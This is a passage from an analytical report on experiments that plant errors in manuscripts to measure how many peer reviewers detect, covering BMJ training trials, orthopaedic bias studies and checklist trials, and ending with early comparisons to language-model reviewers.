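
The editors' ratings barely changed, even though a reviewer who names one more major error out of nine gives the editor important information. One reason may be that the questionnaire covers much besides finding errors. Another is that editors agreed much less about quality (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the two assessors did about the number of errors. Inconsistent ratings make a real difference harder to detect.

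Training didn't make reviewers noticeably slower. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* gives the trial's averages as 117 minutes per review for trained reviewers and 109 for untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Of the 141 people who answered the question after a workshop, 114 (81%) thought their reviews would improve, as did 98 of the 120 people in the self-taught group who went on to review the second manuscript (82%). Their reviews did improve on average, but by far too little to justify that confidence.

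### The third manuscript

By the third manuscript, the trained groups' lead was no longer statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the evidence for a benefit had disappeared. The trained reviewers didn't seem to have forgotten what they had learned, since they found slightly more errors in the third manuscript than in the second. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved by more, from 2.13 errors to 2.71.

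Perhaps the third manuscript was easier, since all three groups spent less time on it than on the earlier ones and still found more errors. Practice may also have helped. By then the untrained reviewers had read two badly flawed trials of the same kind, both with biased randomisation, and their quality scores had risen by 0.17 points without any teaching. Whatever the cause, the untrained group's rise of 0.58 errors between two manuscripts is about as large as the effect of training on the third. A detection rate depends at least as much on which manuscript reviewers receive as on whether they have had a day's training.

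The self-taught group was still ahead by 0.66 errors and the workshop group by 0.47, more than half of each group's initial gain. These leads were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the first manuscript and for the number of comparisons. The second adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, sets a stricter standard for each comparison because testing more differences makes it more likely that one will look real by chance. The result is consistent with a small lasting benefit or with none.

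Self-taught reviewers recommended rejection more often than untrained ones, and this effect did last. On the second manuscript, 92% of the self-taught group, 84% of the workshop group and 76% of the untrained group recommended rejection. On the third, the figures were 91% for the self-taught group and 74% for the untrained group, almost the same gap.

All three manuscripts deserved rejection, so the self-taught group gave better advice. But the reviewers would also have recommended rejection more often if training had only made them harsher, not better at telling sound trials from unsound ones. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to send out a sound paper as well and check whether the trained reviewers recommended rejecting it too.

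### The reviewers who dropped out

Nearly a third of the reviewers had left by the end, and those who left early were weaker than those who stayed. People who reviewed only the first manuscript found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who reviewed at least one more. They also recommended rejection less often (58% compared with 70%). So, apart from any effect of the training, the averages for the later manuscripts come from a somewhat better set of reviewers than the average for the first.

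The bigger worry is that the groups may have lost different kinds of people. Only 120 of the self-taught group, which must have started with about 200, returned a second review. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some of the others ignored the request for one because they had never opened the training package. The untrained group received no package, so it would not have lost reviewers for that reason. If they were right, the self-taught reviewers who remained were the conscientious ones, who might have found more errors even without the training.

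The researchers calculated that the self-taught group's lead in quality scores would have lost its statistical significance if the missing reviewers in both groups had replied and scored 0.46 points below the others. On the first manuscript, the people who later dropped out had scored only 0.13 points lower. The lead is therefore fairly safe from this objection if that gap stayed the same. But the calculation assumes the same shortfall in both groups, and the unopened packages would produce an unequal one. The researchers made no similar calculation for the number of errors.

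Although the groups were smaller than planned, the trial would probably still have detected a difference in quality large enough to matter to an editor. The researchers had aimed for 190 reviewers in each group, assuming that scores would have a standard deviation of 1.2. The scores varied less than that, with a standard deviation of 0.73, and by the same formula about 70 reviewers in each group would have been enough.

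The volunteers may have been unusual, since half of the people the researchers assessed never entered the trial. Knowing about the study may also have changed how hard people worked, and some may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. The researchers argued that all this would have affected the three groups alike, which is a good defence of the comparison between groups but not of the averages. If every group was 20% less diligent than usual, the measured effect of training would be about right, but the detection rate would be too low.

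### After the trial

Schroter and colleagues could not recommend the training they had tested, but the BMJ began offering training to its reviewers the same week. Schroter and Groves (2004), in *BMJ training for peer reviewers*, announced free courses in London and a training pack on the journal's website. They described reviewing as a largely amateur business that newcomers pick up like apprentices, and asked whether reviewers knew what editors wanted from them. The training materials already existed, and a journal can reasonably offer a course that tells reviewers what editors want even if it doesn't help them find many more errors.

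The researchers thought that longer training might do more. Earlier studies had linked postgraduate training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviews, although people who choose such training may be better reviewers to begin with. The researchers suggested something between a one-day workshop and a year's degree. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course* describes a later course of about that length for doctoral students in Berlin. Over about 18 weeks, the students had 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours in small groups, where they reviewed papers that the BMJ was considering. BMJ editors rated their reports before and after the course with the same quality questionnaire, but there was no comparison group of untrained students. Such a group matters because the untrained reviewers in the BMJ trial also improved between the second and third manuscripts.

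In 2023 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of all the randomised trials of reviewer training that it could find up to 27 April 2022. The review covers ten mostly small trials, eight with journal reviewers and two with people who assess grant applications. It concludes that training may lead to little or no improvement in peer review. Its firmest result is that emails reminding reviewers to check a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods and results.

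Cochrane's evidence on error detection came from a single trial of 418 reviewers. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90), or 6 percentage points. These numbers match those for the third manuscript of the BMJ trial, with the workshop and self-taught groups combined.

Schroter and colleagues had found no significant benefit on the third manuscript, yet in this analysis the confidence interval excludes zero. The reviews are the same, but combining the two trained groups gives one larger group and one comparison instead of several, which makes a modest difference easier to detect. Anyone who cites the BMJ trial can therefore say with some justification either that the effect of training had faded by the third manuscript or that a small effect remained.

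Cochrane rated its confidence in this result as low, the second-lowest of four grades, which means that the true effect could be substantially different. It had little confidence in most of its findings because the trials were small and left out important information, and it doubted whether the studies had measured the quality of peer review validly and reliably. Almost twenty years after the BMJ trial ended, Cochrane had found no other trial of whether training helps reviewers detect errors.

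## Later experiments, 2010 to 2019

The BMJ's test manuscripts were so bad that most reviewers recommended rejecting them. Two later experiments in orthopaedic surgery used invented papers that looked good enough to publish and contained only a few subtle errors. Reviewers found even fewer of these errors. Both experiments tested reviewers for bias, so the researchers again counted errors mainly to compare groups of reviewers.

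### One trial with two results

In a 2010 paper in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*, Gwendolyn Emerson, Seth Leopold and colleagues tested for positive-outcome bias, the tendency to favour studies in which a treatment works. They invented a 3,308-patient trial of antibiotics to prevent infection after surgery. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, all the patients in the invented trial received a dose before a joint replacement or spine operation, and half continued on antibiotics for another 24 hours. Surgeons were still debating which approach was better, so either answer would have been useful to them.

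The researchers wrote two versions of the paper, one in which patients on one of the regimens had fewer infections and one in which the regimens did equally well. The versions were otherwise identical and contained the same five errors. Apart from the errors, the trial was well designed, and the paper followed CONSORT, a standard for reporting randomised trials.

The reviewers worked for *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. They knew that a test manuscript might reach them during the year, and they could opt out, but nobody told them which manuscript it was or what the study was about. Of the 238 reviewers assigned to one version or the other, 210 (88%) returned a review.

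| | Treatment made a difference | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 (8%) | 0.85 (17%) |
| Recommended publication, both journals | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* | 98% | 71% |
| *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* | 97% | 90% |

Reviewers found about twice as many errors in the version of the paper that reported no difference as in the positive version, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. Those who saw the positive version mentioned an average of 0.41 of the five errors, so at least 59% of them mentioned none. They also scored its methods section higher (8.24 compared with 7.53), although the two methods sections were identical.

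This experiment is much better evidence than Mahoney's typing error that a paper's results affect how many errors reviewers report, because the groups were several times larger and the researchers had planned the comparison. The reason for the effect is less clear. Reviewers may have read the version that found no difference more sceptically, or they may have noticed the same small faults in both versions and left them out of a favourable report. They had good reason to check the no-difference version closely, since careless measurement can hide a real effect, but the positive version deserved the same attention because careless methods can also produce a false one.

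Reviewers from the same two journals, given the same errors to find, found 8% or 17% of them depending on the invented trial's result. A language model tested on only one version would need to be compared with the human score for that version.

The evidence on recommendations is less consistent. Emerson and colleagues concluded in their abstract for the Peer Review Congress that the bias was present at one journal but not the other. At *Clinical Orthopaedics* the gap between 97% and 90% was not statistically significant, but its reviewers may still have had the bias. The confidence intervals for the two journals overlap widely, many of the reviewers had worked for both, and 97% leaves almost no room for a positive result to help a paper further.

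Reviewers' preferences may also have little effect on what a journal publishes. Of 855 studies submitted to *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, the journal accepted 21.3% of those with positive findings and 23.0% of the rest. Editors may correct for their reviewers' preferences, or surgeons may submit negative studies only when they are unusually strong. The low acceptance rate suggests that the invented trial was much better than most of the journal's submissions.

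The Scandinavian experiment of 1994 had shown a similar pattern. Its reviewers read a paper either in English or in their own language, and Povl Riis, one of the experimenters, told Science News that they rated the English version higher and missed more of its errors. English may have made the work seem more important. But people also notice less in a second language, so the reviewers might have missed those errors whatever they thought of the paper.

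### Famous authors

In a later trial at *Clinical Orthopaedics*, published in JAMA in 2016, Kanu Okike and colleagues tested whether authors' names have the same effect as results. They invented a study of team training to improve communication and safety in the operating room, and the paper describing it contained five subtle errors. According to HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts* (2016), the supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, both from prominent institutions.

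The journal lets authors choose whether to show reviewers their names, so neither version would have looked odd. Of about 260 reviewers, 119 (46%) completed a review. Sixty-two saw the famous names and 57 did not.

The trial's registry entry, the University of Washington's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, lists three predictions. Reviewers who saw the authors' names would be more likely to recommend publication, give the methods higher scores and notice fewer of the errors.

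The first two predictions came true. Among reviewers who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. Those who saw the names also scored the paper about one point higher on a ten-point scale, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight categories.

The third prediction failed. Both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average (below 20%), with no difference between the groups. Such low counts left little room for a difference. If the counts varied about as much as counts of rare events usually do, a trial of this size would probably have detected a gap as large as the one in the antibiotics experiment, but could easily have missed a gap half that size. Famous names therefore probably don't make reviewers overlook as many errors as a welcome result does, but they may have a smaller effect.

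Okike told Retraction Watch, in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), that the most notable part of the error analysis was how few errors reviewers found, though he thought the significance of this was unclear. He and his colleagues had made the errors subtle so that they would not lower the paper's perceived quality, and he said reviewers may have been looking at larger issues "as opposed to typos".

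The experimenters made the errors subtle because they needed a paper that reviewers might plausibly accept. They were testing whether a famous name or a welcome result changes recommendations, and most reviewers would have rejected a paper with nine major errors, as in the BMJ's experiments, whoever had written it. The lower detection rates in orthopaedics therefore don't show that surgeons are worse reviewers than the BMJ's. If some of the errors were close to typing mistakes, a reviewer could miss all five and still give the editor sound advice.

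One advantage of these papers over the BMJ's is that they look sound but have a few faults, which makes them closer to what a good journal might publish. A reviewer who recommends accepting such a paper may be the last expert to check it. The 8% detection rate comes from a group in which nearly everyone recommended publication.

Okike's result on names seems to contradict the BMJ's 1998 experiment, in which reviewers who could not see the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection. The results may differ because Okike and his colleagues chose two leaders of the profession, and names presumably help a paper only if reviewers admire the people behind them. But they compared famous names with no names and did not test unknown ones, so their trial can't separate the effect of prestige from the effect of knowing who wrote a paper.

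Both orthopaedic experiments depended on secrecy. Okike and his colleagues didn't register their trial in advance, because a reviewer might have come across the entry. As a result, outsiders can't use the registry to check whether the three predictions came before the results. After the reviews were in, the researchers told the participants which paper was fake, so that nobody would introduce the training because of it.

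These difficulties help explain why such experiments are rare. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found 22 randomised trials, up to June 2015, of ways to improve peer review at medical journals. Only two, both at the BMJ, used manuscripts with added errors. The review excluded tests of reviewer bias, so it does not count the antibiotics experiment. *The present and future of peer review*, a more recent overview, lists further obstacles: consent is hard to obtain, the participating journals and manuscripts may be unrepresentative, and some scientists dislike being audited.

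### A spoof sent to 304 journals

The best-known test of peer review from this period measured how many journals accepted a flawed paper, not how many errors reviewers found. In 2013 John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent a spoof paper with fatal flaws to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read, and that 157 (52%) had accepted it.

Bohannon counted journals' decisions. The 157 journals that accepted the paper could include some that never sent it to a reviewer and some that ignored a reviewer who identified every flaw. Rejections are just as ambiguous, because an editor may turn a paper down for being dull or off topic without anyone having noticed the flaws.

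Bohannon's spoof tested each journal's whole process, including the decision to publish, so the 48% figure does not measure how often reviewers caught the flaws. About half the journals failed at some point in that process. The other experiments could not test this, because researchers collected the reviews and no journal had to decide whether to publish. An author or reader may care more about how a journal did than about any reviewer's score, but Bohannon's result is not a useful human baseline for a model that writes reviews.

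### Flaws that authors made themselves

None of these experiments shows whether reviewers are better at finding natural errors than planted ones. The best evidence on this concerns omissions, which are easier to list than other flaws.

Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014) studied reports of randomised trials published in 2012 by a group of BioMed Central medical journals that used open peer review, in which authors and reviewers know each other's identity. They examined how the description of each trial's methods changed between submission and publication, what changes the reviewers had requested and whether the authors had made them. Their list of flaws therefore came from the manuscripts themselves. A manuscript that doesn't explain how patients were assigned to treatments, for example, is deficient whether or not a reviewer mentions it.

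*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* reports that reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies. This is slightly below the BMJ's rates for planted errors and slightly above those in the antibiotics experiment. It suggests that detection rates are low for real papers as well as invented ones, but the similarity between the figures is probably a coincidence. Researchers may run a trial well but describe it badly, and a reviewer who trusts them may not ask for the missing details.

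The choice of papers probably also lowered the figure. The set included only published manuscripts, not those rejected because reviewers had found too much wrong with them, so the reviewers who caught the most may be under-represented. The experiments with planted errors avoid this problem because they count every report, whatever the reviewer recommends.

*Four Proposals* also cites hundreds of studies that have found errors and omissions in published medical articles, and blames peer reviewers for failing to detect them. These studies are weaker evidence, because a flaw in a published article shows that the process failed to remove it, but the author or editor may have ignored a reviewer who pointed it out. To find out, researchers need the reviewers' reports, which most journals keep confidential.

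Reviewers can also make a manuscript worse. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* mentions evidence that reviewers sometimes ask for inappropriate revisions to the description of a trial's methods. Such requests resemble false positives.

### Reviewers with a checklist

If reviewers miss omissions because they don't think to look for them, a checklist should help. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* by comparing early-career reviewers who used COBPeer, an online tool based on CONSORT, with the usual peer-review process.

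The comparison was designed like a diagnostic study of a blood test, with the reviewer in place of the test and inadequate reporting in place of the disease. Such a study needs a reference standard, a separate verdict on each case that counts as the truth. For a trial report, that means deciding item by item whether the report includes the information that CONSORT requires.

This gives a more complete answer key than a list of planted errors, because it also covers the items that the authors reported properly. Researchers can count a complaint about one of those items as a mistake, so they can calculate both the share of inadequate items that reviewers flag and the share of adequate items that they leave alone. A reviewer who objected to everything would score zero on the second measure.

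The checklist users were beginners, while the usual process relied on whichever reviewers the journals had chosen. The comparison can therefore show whether beginners with a checklist would be a useful addition to a journal's process, but not how much a checklist would help a given reviewer.

A small study by Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley, reported in the abstracts of the Peer Review Congress, compared the same people with and without a checklist. She asked readers with doctorates to look for propaganda, such as vague terms and hidden controversy, in five published reports of trials on social anxiety. She had found 78 instances herself. The first eight participants, working only from a definition, found an average of five. When they reread the reports with a 32-item checklist, their answers agreed with hers an average of 74% of the time.

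The two results are on different scales, since a participant could also agree with Gambrill that something was absent. The participants always used the list second, when they already knew the papers. The list of flaws rested on one person's judgement, and reasonable readers will disagree more about this subject than about whether a report gives the number of patients. Still, the participants found so little without the list that their first scores can't be a good measure of what they could recognise.

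Reminding reviewers to use a checklist seems to achieve little, as Cochrane's review concluded. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, which reports two randomised trials of such reminders, cites a similar failure in a trial by Jones and colleagues. That trial gave reviewers the main outcome registered for each study so that they could check whether the paper reported the same one, but published papers did not match their registry entries more often.

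Reviewers may have been too busy for another unpaid task, or no more familiar with the guidelines than the authors were. Perhaps they did comment more and the authors did not respond properly. These trials measured the finished articles, so they can't show how many omissions the reviewers noticed.

In the trials that *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined, adding a statistical reviewer improved the quality of the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98), while checklists made no detectable difference. The estimate for statistical reviewers comes from only two small trials at one Spanish journal, and it also measures manuscript quality rather than detection rates.

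One small study of natural errors was more favourable to reviewers. A Peer Review Congress abstract describes an assessment of 12 BMJ articles that had gone through 21 rounds of review by 45 reviewers. The researchers scored how well the whole process, including editors' comments and authors' replies, dealt with two kinds of error. The median score was 4.5 for errors in the study itself and 2 for "mental model" errors, which seem to be faults in the assumptions behind a study. They concluded that the BMJ's process was effective at detecting and managing the first kind but much less effective at recognising the second.

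The contrast with the planted-error experiments is smaller than it looks. This study scored reviewers, editors and authors together over several rounds, while the BMJ's earlier experiments scored one reviewer's first report. It also covered only 12 papers. But the weakness it found resembles one from the training trial, whose reviewers often caught biased randomisation but seldom questioned the reason for doing the study.

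## How much of the low rate comes from the way it was measured

Before any training, reviewers of the BMJ's first test manuscript mentioned an average of 29% of its major errors. Some may have noticed errors they didn't report, and others might have noticed more with extra time or a better reason to look. Critics and the experimenters have suggested several such explanations, and the published numbers allow a rough check of most of them.

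### Stopping at a fatal flaw

A reviewer who has found a good reason to reject a paper doesn't have to look for another. Trisha Greenhalgh's letter to Times Higher Education describes stopping at that point with the BMJ's 1998 manuscript, and Schroter and colleagues conceded that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper.

In both the BMJ training trial and the migraine experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the rest. If early stopping were the main cause of the low rate, these reviewers should have reported fewer. A reviewer needs only one good reason to recommend rejection, but has to tell the authors everything they need to fix when asking for revisions. Early stopping can also hardly explain why the migraine reviewers who asked for revisions mentioned only 29.6% of the major errors.

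Omissions may still explain much of the low rate among reviewers who recommended rejection, because reviewers who notice the most errors are probably the most likely to reject a paper. Suppose those reviewers noticed six of the nine errors and reported three, while everyone else noticed two and reported both. The reviewers who recommended rejection would report more errors than the others despite leaving out half of those they noticed. About two thirds of the BMJ's reviewers recommended rejecting the first manuscript, so omissions on that scale would lower the average a lot.

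Another check is to compare manuscripts with different numbers of planted errors. If reviewers tended to stop after two or three points, they would mention about the same number of errors however many a manuscript contained. The table counts major and minor errors together.

| Experiment | Errors planted | Errors mentioned, on average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1998 | 8 | about 2 | 25% |
| BMJ training trial | 14 | 3.4 to 4.1 | 25% to 30% |
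| Migraine experiment | 23 | 6.4 | 28% |

The number of errors reviewers mentioned rose almost in proportion to the number planted. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that reviewers stop after finding a fixed number of errors. However, the manuscripts also differed in subject and in how hard their errors were to find, so the shares of errors found may be similar partly by coincidence.

The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a study with a contrary result. Its 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Each reader found about two, no more than the BMJ's reviewers found among eight errors. The readers may have given up early, or most of the discrepancies may have been very hard to see.

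A direct test would be to send the same manuscript to two groups of reviewers and ask one for an ordinary review and the other for a list of every flaw. None of the main experiments included this comparison. Early stopping is still a plausible explanation for some of the low rate, but it can't explain all of it, because the reviewers with the least reason to stop early did worse.

### Time, stakes and being in a study

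Reviewers in the BMJ training trial usually spent a little under two hours on a manuscript, which is not long for finding nine major errors and writing a report. But they found the most errors in the third manuscript, on which they spent the least time. That manuscript may have been easier.

Better evidence comes from a 2010 trial at the BMJ by van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, who told some reviewers that their signed reports might appear on the journal's website beside the published paper. The other reviewers' reports went only to the author, as usual. The prospect of publication led reviewers to spend about 25 minutes longer on the review but did not change its quality to any important degree.

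The trial measured the quality of reviews, though, not how many errors reviewers found. The training trial showed that quality ratings can fail to reflect a real gain in detection, so the extra 25 minutes might have helped reviewers find a few more errors without changing the ratings much.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined trials in which reviewers learned that authors, other reviewers or the public would see their names. Their reports improved by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24). On the BMJ training trial's scale, that would be about 0.1 points, a quarter of the difference its researchers thought would matter to an editor.

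Knowing about the study seems to have made little difference to how many weaknesses reviewers found. In the BMJ's 1998 experiment, one group thought the paper was an ordinary submission, and another worked under the same conditions but knew about the study. Together, these two groups found about as many weaknesses as the other reviewers. The combined figure could hide a small difference between the two groups, but a large one would probably have shown.

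Reviewers who did not know about the study may have been more willing to send a report. The numbers in *Impact of interventions* imply that about 62% of them did, compared with 51% of those who knew, although chance could explain a gap of this size. In the antibiotics experiment, reviewers did not know which manuscript was the test, and they found at most 17% of the errors.

Low stakes and short reviews therefore seem to explain little of the low rate, at least within the range journals have tested. None of these trials tested whether reviewers would find more errors if they were paid to spend two days on a paper instead of two unpaid hours.

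### Errors that reviewers saw but left out

Reviewers may leave a flaw out of their report not only because they have already decided to reject the paper, but also because they think the flaw too small to mention, want to spare the authors, or have put their main objection elsewhere. Greenhalgh gave her overall verdict in a covering letter, and presumed that the researchers had not taken such letters into account.

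EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises the antibiotics experiment, in which reviewers mentioned half as many errors when the treatment worked. One possible reason is that a favourable result also leads reviewers to keep criticisms to themselves.

The evidence that reviewers held back when authors would see their names is weak. In the 1998 BMJ experiment, signed reports mentioned slightly fewer weaknesses than unsigned ones, but chance could explain the difference.

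Minor errors are the ones reviewers would be most likely to notice but not mention. In *Keep calm and carry on*, the BMJ's reviewers mentioned an average of 0.85 to 1.09 of the five minor errors in each manuscript, or 17% to 22%. A reviewer with several serious problems to describe may reasonably skip a small one, but small errors may also be harder to see.

To learn which errors reviewers noticed, researchers could ask them for private notes as they read and compare the notes with their reports. This would be more reliable than asking them afterwards, because people who have just read the correct answer often believe they already knew it.

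### Disagreement about what counts as an error

The experimenters decided what was wrong with each manuscript and how serious it was, and a reviewer may honestly disagree. According to a tutorial from BioMed Central, a publisher of medical journals, what counts as a fatal flaw is quite subjective, and some people will think a flaw can be repaired when others think it is fatal. Douglas Altman, a medical statistician, told The BMJ that there is "no truth about what is a reliable paper", though he accepted the evidence that reviewers miss a lot.

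The two assessors in the training trial agreed closely on how many errors each report mentioned, but this doesn't show that reviewers would have agreed with the list of planted errors. The effect of such disagreement is easy to estimate.

Disputes about which errors are major make little difference to the detection rate. The rate is 25% to 30% when all 14 errors in each BMJ manuscript count equally, and 29% to 34% for the major errors alone.

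It would matter more if most reviewers did not consider some of the planted errors to be errors, and so were right not to mention them. If one of the nine major errors in the first manuscript was invalid in this way and nobody mentioned it, the rate for the other eight would be 32%. With two such errors it would be 37%, and with three 43%. Five of the nine would have to be invalid for the rate to exceed 60%. That much disagreement is unlikely, because the BMJ's researchers wrote the errors to be serious and published them for anyone to check.

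### Who took part

About half of the reviewers assessed for the training trial never joined it, and many who joined dropped out. *Impact of interventions* rated both BMJ planted-error experiments at high risk of bias from missing data.

The reviewers who didn't take part were probably no better than those who did. People who left the trial after one manuscript had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, fewer than those who stayed. If the reviewers who never joined would have found equally few, the average for everyone assessed would have been about 2.3 errors, or 26%, and the published rate is slightly too high.

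That assumption could be wrong, because busy specialists may be both the best reviewers and the most likely to refuse. *Keep calm and carry on* adds that some participants may not have known randomised trial methods well and might have done better with other kinds of study. An editor would try to choose a reviewer for a clinical trial who knew how trials work, so the chosen reviewers may find more errors than the average reviewer in the journal's pool.

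### How much reviewers differ

The spread of the scores roughly indicates how much the choice of reviewer matters. Even if all reviewers were equally good, their scores would differ by chance, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Any spread beyond that suggests that some reviewers consistently report more errors than others.

In the first BMJ manuscript, the average reviewer mentioned 2.58 of the nine major errors, a share of 0.287. Suppose that every reviewer had this same chance of mentioning each error, and that mentioning one made no difference to the chance of mentioning another. The variance of their scores, which is the square of the standard deviation, would be

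9 × 0.287 × (1 − 0.287) = 1.84

and the standard deviation would be √1.84, or 1.36 errors. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the actual standard deviation as 1.9, so the actual variance was 1.9², or 3.61. This is almost twice what chance alone would produce.

The extra variance implies that the errors in a report tend to come together. A reviewer who mentions one is more likely than average to mention another. If ρ stands for the correlation between any two errors within a reviewer's report, the expected variance is

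1.84 × (1 + 8ρ)

where 8 is the number of other errors that each error can go together with. For this to equal 3.61, 1 + 8ρ has to be 1.96, so ρ is 0.12.

Even a correlation of 0.12 implies large differences between reviewers. If it comes entirely from some reviewers reporting more errors than others, their individual rates average 29% with a standard deviation of √(0.12 × 0.287 × 0.713), or about 16 percentage points. A reviewer one standard deviation above the average would mention about 44% of the errors, and a reviewer one standard deviation below would mention about 13%.

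The real differences between reviewers are probably larger, because the calculation treats all nine errors as equally hard to find. Suppose reviewers mention three of the errors 60% of the time and the other six 13.5% of the time, which keeps the average at 29%. Chance would then produce a standard deviation of only 1.19, because most reviewers would catch a similar number of the easy errors and few of the hard ones. Differences between reviewers would have to account for more of the actual spread.

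The 1998 experiment roughly confirms this. If every reviewer had had a 25% chance of mentioning each of the eight weaknesses, about 10% would have mentioned none, but 16% mentioned none.

For the third manuscript, in which reviewers found an average of 3.05 errors with a standard deviation of 1.8, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.08. The weaker reviewers had tended to drop out by then, which would make the rest more alike. For minor errors, the standard deviation was 0.8, roughly what chance alone would produce or slightly less. Perhaps reviewers who noticed several small faults mentioned only one.

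These figures are evidence against one version of the early-stopping argument, that everyone stopped after about three errors. That would have made the scores unusually close together, and they were unusually far apart. But they would also have been far apart if some reviewers had stopped after one error while others listed everything they saw. The calculation shows that reviewers differ in how much they report, but not whether they differ in skill or only in how much they choose to write.

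### What several reviewers would find together

If each reviewer has a 29% chance of mentioning an error, each has a 71% chance of missing it. The chance that three independent reviewers all miss it is 0.71³, or 36%, so the panel detection rate would be 64%.

This calculation again assumes that all errors are equally hard to find, which they are not. Schroter and colleagues reported that reviewers in the BMJ training trial mentioned the biased randomisation more often than any other error. When several reviewers catch the same easy error, the second and third reports add fewer new ones.

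The example with three easy errors and six hard ones shows the size of this effect. At least one of three reviewers would catch an easy error 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³) and a hard one 35% of the time (1 − 0.865³). The average over the nine errors is 55%.

| | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equally hard | 29% | 50% | 64% |
| Three easy errors, six hard ones | 29% | 45% | 55% |

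The gap widens as an editor tries to catch a larger share of the errors. Catching 90% would take seven reviewers if all errors were equally hard to find, but 14 in the second case, which is more than any journal asks to review a paper.

If an editor picks reviewers independently from the same pool, differences between reviewers do not lower the panel detection rate on average. They make panels more unequal, since one editor may get three thorough reports and another three thin ones. An editor can do better than random choice by combining people who notice different things, such as a statistician and a practising doctor. Three specialists with the same training would probably do worse, because they would tend to miss the same errors.

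All these panel figures are calculated rather than measured. Schroter and colleagues reported averages for individual reviewers but no panel detection rate, and the main published results of the other experiments don't include one either. Researchers with the original scores could measure one without recruiting more reviewers. Each manuscript in the BMJ training trial had more than 400 reviewers, so they could draw three reports on the same manuscript at random, count the errors that at least one mentions, and repeat this thousands of times.

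### Complaints about errors that do not exist

Schroter and colleagues counted the planted errors identified in each report but did not give a count of false positives. The main published results of the other experiments with planted errors do not include one either.

The BMJ's quality ratings don't show whether reviewers' complaints were correct. The editors judged, among other things, whether reviewers gave reasons for their comments, but a well-argued complaint can still be mistaken. The training trial also doesn't show whether trained reviewers found more errors because they had become better at spotting them or because they complained more in general.

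*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in another field. It tested whether language models notice when a doctor's note leaves out something from the consultation. One set-up flagged 40.3% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 31.8% of the intact notes, so its flags were weak evidence that anything was missing. Fox and colleagues could find this out because they had a complete version of each note.

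The BMJ's researchers could have done something similar by sending some reviewers the original trial reports, without the planted errors. Somebody would still have had to check each criticism, because the originals would have contained errors of their own. But if reviewers had criticised the randomisation as often in the original as in the altered version, their criticisms of the altered version would not have been evidence that they had spotted the planted error.

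Human reviewers may well make few false complaints, but the existing experiments can't confirm that. A low detection rate with almost no false complaints would be far more useful to an editor than the same rate with many.

### A similar rate outside journals

Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in the drafts. They caught false statements and omissions at about the same rate.

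A message to a patient is much shorter than a trial report, and the doctor checking it has to decide whether it is safe to send, not whether it deserves publication. The rest of the message still matters after the doctor finds one mistake, whereas one fatal flaw can be enough to reject a manuscript. The similar rate therefore suggests that people can miss most planted errors even without the habits particular to peer review.

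The comparison is weak evidence because nobody matched the two sets of errors for difficulty. Fox and colleagues treat the doctors' results as only indicative, because the doctors had a different task and different texts.

### What the rate measures

A detection rate near 30% measures the share of planted errors that reviewers report when an editor asks for an ordinary review of a particular manuscript. Reviewers may notice errors that they leave out of their reports, so they noticed at least this share, unless assessors gave credit for vague remarks or lucky guesses.

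The low rate is much weaker evidence of what experts can find than of what they report in an ordinary review. To measure what they can find, researchers would have to tell reviewers to look for every error, give them enough time, and check their false positives. On the same BMJ manuscript, such reviewers might find 35% of the major errors or 70%, and the existing experiments don't show which is closer.

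## Language models against the human figures, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, people were citing low detection rates at medical journals as a reason to use language models in peer review. Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, cited the migraine experiment and the BMJ's experiments as evidence that flawed papers often get past human reviewers, then tested whether GPT-4 could catch errors. However, the model and the human reviewers did different tasks. GPT-4 is long out of date, but this problem also affects newer tests.

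### GPT-4 and thirteen short papers

Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers and planted one error in each, such as a mathematical mistake or a false inference from data. GPT-4 found seven of the 13 errors, or 54%. Eight other models, including Google's Bard, found none. Some made complaints that a bad human reviewer might make, such as that a theoretical paper contained no experiments.

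The researchers tested GPT-4 with three prompts. It found five errors when asked to check whether the paper's claims were valid. It found six when the same request began with a worked example of a false claim, and seven when the researchers gave it a few sentences at a time and asked after each part whether anything in it was wrong.

Liu and Shah collected three answers to each of three prompts and counted an error as found if any of the nine answers identified it. That makes sense for a journal, which can ask a model nine times at little cost, but it makes the 54% more like the detection rate of a panel than that of a single reviewer.

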